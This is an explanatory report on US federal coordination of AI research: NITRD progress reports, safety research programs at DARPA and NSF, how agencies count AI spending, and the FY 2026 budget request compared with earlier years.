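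The second report, the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), came out in July 2024. Unlike the 2019 and 2023 plans, it names the working group on its cover, along with the group's two parent subcommittees. Its twelve writers, each from a different office, included the group's three co-chairs and its technical coordinator. The report lists agencies alphabetically under each of the 2023 plan's nine strategies.

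Both reports describe research on making AI trustworthy. The first includes DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence program as an example. Federal Times' *Can the federal government be sure its AI isn't biased* (2019) describes a system from the program that identified a bird in a picture as a downy woodpecker and gave its reason in English: the bird was black and white with a red spot on its crown. A second neural network, trained together with the image classifier, wrote the explanation. Such explanations can help people spot mistakes, though a plausible one doesn't prove that the classifier relied on the features it mentions.

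The first report also includes some discouraging results. NSF-funded researchers attacked several apparently strong defenses for neural networks and often broke them, and OSTP concluded that AI security would be a long-lasting problem. Another NSF-funded study found that fairness criteria for algorithms generally do not improve people's well-being over time and can do harm.

The clearest example of safety research in the second report is the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, which NSF runs with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The program funds basic research on learning systems whose safety can be established with high confidence. Researchers who claim that a system meets a safety specification must support the claim with mathematical proof or analysis that experiments confirm.

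DARPA's Assured Autonomy program produced a system that warns a landing aircraft of objects on or near the runway. In eight test flights in commercial airspace, the system gave no false alarms and missed no objects, but eight flights are too few to establish how often it would fail in regular use.

### Examples rather than measurements

Neither report measures progress against targets. OSTP called the activities in the first report "highlights" that offer "a glimpse" of federal research. The National Science and Technology Council acknowledged that the second report was "not meant to be exhaustive" and that it left out classified work and some smaller programs.

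The second report's only table has a row for each strategy and a column for each of 21 agencies, with an X wherever an agency makes "some level of effort". Eleven agencies have an X for safety and security. NSF received an X partly for a dedicated research program, but the Department of Veterans Affairs received the same mark for continuing to evaluate how to fit safety and security into its AI framework.

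The report's only chart shows federal spending on AI research, one of the seven metrics in the 2023 plan. The report has no table or chart for the other six. The council still concluded that agencies had made "a comprehensive response" to the plan. The report's examples cannot support that conclusion because they show where agencies are active but not whether they are doing enough. Some of the work it covers dates from as early as 2020, three years before the plan came out.

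Federal Times made a similar criticism of the first report, finding it "glowing" but light on details. OSTP wrote, for example, that the Department of Homeland Security had made bias and fairness priorities, but did not say how this had affected the department's research.

### How agencies count AI spending

NITRD sorts computing research into 12 Program Component Areas, and each agency assigns its spending to them by the main emphasis of the research. AI became a separate area with the budget request for fiscal year (FY) 2020, after a February 2019 executive order required a standard way of accounting for AI research. Federal Budget IQ (2019), a budget analysis service, noted that the FY 2020 NITRD supplement was the first to include agencies' AI spending.

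The AI area covers work that is mainly about AI, such as machine learning, general methods for machine vision and chips optimized for neural networks. Research on robots goes under robotics, even if it involves a lot of AI, and most cybersecurity research goes under cybersecurity. Agencies estimate how much of the work in these other areas is also AI research and report that amount separately as the "AI crosscut".

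NIH, for example, put an estimated $1,323.2 million into the area for managing and analyzing large datasets in FY 2025, and reported $533.1 million of this as AI. Because the data area's total already includes that $533.1 million, adding the AI total to the totals for the other areas would count it twice.

The crosscut is a rougher figure than the AI area because someone has to decide what fraction of each program is AI. More than half of it comes from NIH, whose fractions barely change from year to year. In FY 2024, FY 2025 and the FY 2026 request, NIH counted as AI 40.3% of its data research, 24.3% of its computing infrastructure and 37.7% of its human-computer interaction research. NIH probably applies a standard percentage to each area rather than adding up projects, at least when it projects future years.

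### Why the totals differ

Totals differ in whether they include defense and whether they cover the AI area alone or add the crosscut, which often nearly doubles the total. For FY 2021, NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* shows a nondefense request of $912 million in the AI area and $590.5 million elsewhere, or $1.5 billion in all. Later NITRD totals include the Defense Department.

The change probably explains much of the gap between two figures for FY 2023. GAO cited a request of $1.8 billion for nondefense AI research, while NITRD later put actual spending at $3.1 billion. Comparing early totals with recent ones would therefore exaggerate the growth in spending. NITRD also warned that its AI figures are comparable only with its other AI figures, so the 2016 plan's figure of $1.1 billion for 2015 is not a sound starting point for a trend.

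Totals also change as a budget goes from request to spending. Petersen (2024), in *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a request of $3.1 billion for FY 2024. NITRD's figure after Congress enacted the budget was just under $3.0 billion, but the actual figure in the May 2026 supplement is $3.9 billion.

The National Science and Technology Council explains that actual spending tends to exceed requests in high-priority fields, because researchers submit more proposals and agencies fund more of them. Agencies may also have started classifying more of their existing work as AI, which would raise the total without any new research.

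### The request for fiscal year 2026

The National Science and Technology Council's May 2026 supplement has the latest figures, in millions of dollars:

| | FY 2024 (actual) | FY 2025 (estimated) | FY 2026 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI area | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI work in other areas | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| Total | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

The FY 2026 request was about 22% below estimated spending for the year before in the AI area and 46% below it for AI work in other areas, or about a third below it overall. But spending tends to exceed requests, so the FY 2025 request is probably a better baseline for judging how far the administration meant to reduce AI research. Compared with that request, the FY 2026 request was only 6% lower for the AI area and 15% lower overall.

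Five agencies account for about four-fifths of the request for the AI area (again in millions of dollars):

| Agency | FY 2025 (estimated) | FY 2026 (requested) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 549.4 | 412.0 | −25% |
| Defense, without DARPA | 429.9 | 340.3 | −21% |
| Energy, without its nuclear security agency | 401.1 | 313.3 | −22% |
| DARPA | 323.9 | 241.8 | −25% |
| NIH | 289.2 | 171.9 | −41% |

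NIH ranks last of the five here, but it would rank first if AI work in other areas were included, with about $1.26 billion in FY 2025 compared with NSF's $890 million. The Defense Department's request is a cut only because its FY 2025 figure includes $100 million in supplemental funding. Without that money, the request would be a 3% increase.

NSF's funding in the AI area would have fallen by a quarter, but its computing research as a whole would have shrunk by 57%. AI's share of NSF's computing spending would therefore have risen from 28% to 49%. The agency also planned to move some AI research out of computer science. In its own FY 2026 request, NSF proposed cutting AI funding for its computing directorate from $342.2 million in FY 2024 to $284.5 million and raising it for biology from $20 million to $50 million.

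Borges, in *Innovation Lightbulb*, calculated that the president's budget would have cut all federal R&D by 22%, about the same as the cut to the AI area. Computing research in general would have fallen more, by a third. The council attributed the reductions in computing partly to efficiency and cost savings, without identifying the programs that agencies would end.

### What Congress enacted

These 2026 figures are the president's request, and Congress decides how much agencies receive. Congress has since passed full-year FY 2026 appropriations for the Defense Department, NIH, the Energy Department, NASA and NSF, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. But the agencies themselves assign their money to Program Component Areas, so the appropriations do not show total AI funding. The council warned that its 2026 figures "do not necessarily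 reflect final spending". If the next supplement follows the usual format, it should include an estimate based on enacted funding.

The May 2026 supplement also does not cover FY 2027, although the White House had published its budget request for that year by early April. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reported that the request included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10% cut to nondefense R&D. Neither figure is comparable with NITRD's AI totals, since the first covers only one kind of project and the second every field.

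The figures are behind partly because the supplement was late. The supplement also serves as the AI budget report that the 2020 Act requires. The president submitted the FY 2026 budget on 2 May 2025, so the Act's 90-day deadline fell at the end of July. The supplement came out about nine months later, when the fiscal year was more than half over.

### The dashboard and the program directory

NITRD also publishes its AI budget figures on an online dashboard, broken down by year, agency and Program Component Area. In January 2026 its latest figures were from the FY 2025 request. On 28 October 2026 NITRD still linked to the dashboard from the working group's page, under the new name "SI R&D".

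NITRD describes the dashboard as covering nondefense spending, but that description seems out of date. The dashboard's FY 2025 chart includes the Missile Defense Agency, the Space Force and other military bodies. The budget supplement that supplies its figures also includes defense. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* found $314 million for DARPA and $233 million for the rest of the Defense Department in that year's request for the AI area.

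The AI Research Program Repository was a searchable directory of federal grant programs, meant to help researchers find funding and partners. NITRD first posted it on 17 December 2021. Users could filter programs by agency, by strategy, and by whether they advanced AI itself or applied it to another field, such as materials discovery. The repository listed 140 programs, according to an early description in NITRD's *AI Research Program Repository*, and more than 220 by April 2024.

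The directory no longer appears on NITRD's website. In April 2025 NITRD's *Publications* page still listed it, along with an inventory of testbeds, facilities where researchers can try out AI systems. By March 2026 the site's menu had no link to the directory, and by 28 October NITRD had removed both resources from the *Publications* page. It has not given a reason. The databases may still exist elsewhere.

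The 2024 progress report refers readers to the directory for details of agencies' programs, and one of the 2023 plan's seven metrics is the number of testbeds in NITRD's inventory. Without the directory and inventory, outsiders have a harder time checking the progress reports or seeing whether the number of testbeds has changed.

### Outside reviews

GAO's reviews of federal AI management have mostly not covered the coordination of research. Its September 2025 survey does not evaluate the working group's performance. A December 2023 audit covered agencies' own use of AI. In that audit, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and by July 2025 it found that agencies had implemented four of them.

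One of those recommendations did concern coordination, but on regulating AI rather than research. OSTP and the Select Committee were responsible for deciding which agencies had to carry out certain duties under an executive order from Trump's first term. GAO wanted OSTP to tell the chosen agencies, because some didn't know they were on the list and so were unsure what they had to do. OSTP disagreed. According to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*, OSTP pointed to the six responsibilities that the order already gave such agencies, including promoting sustained investment in AI research. GAO stood by its recommendation, since a list of duties doesn't help an agency much if it doesn't know they apply to it.
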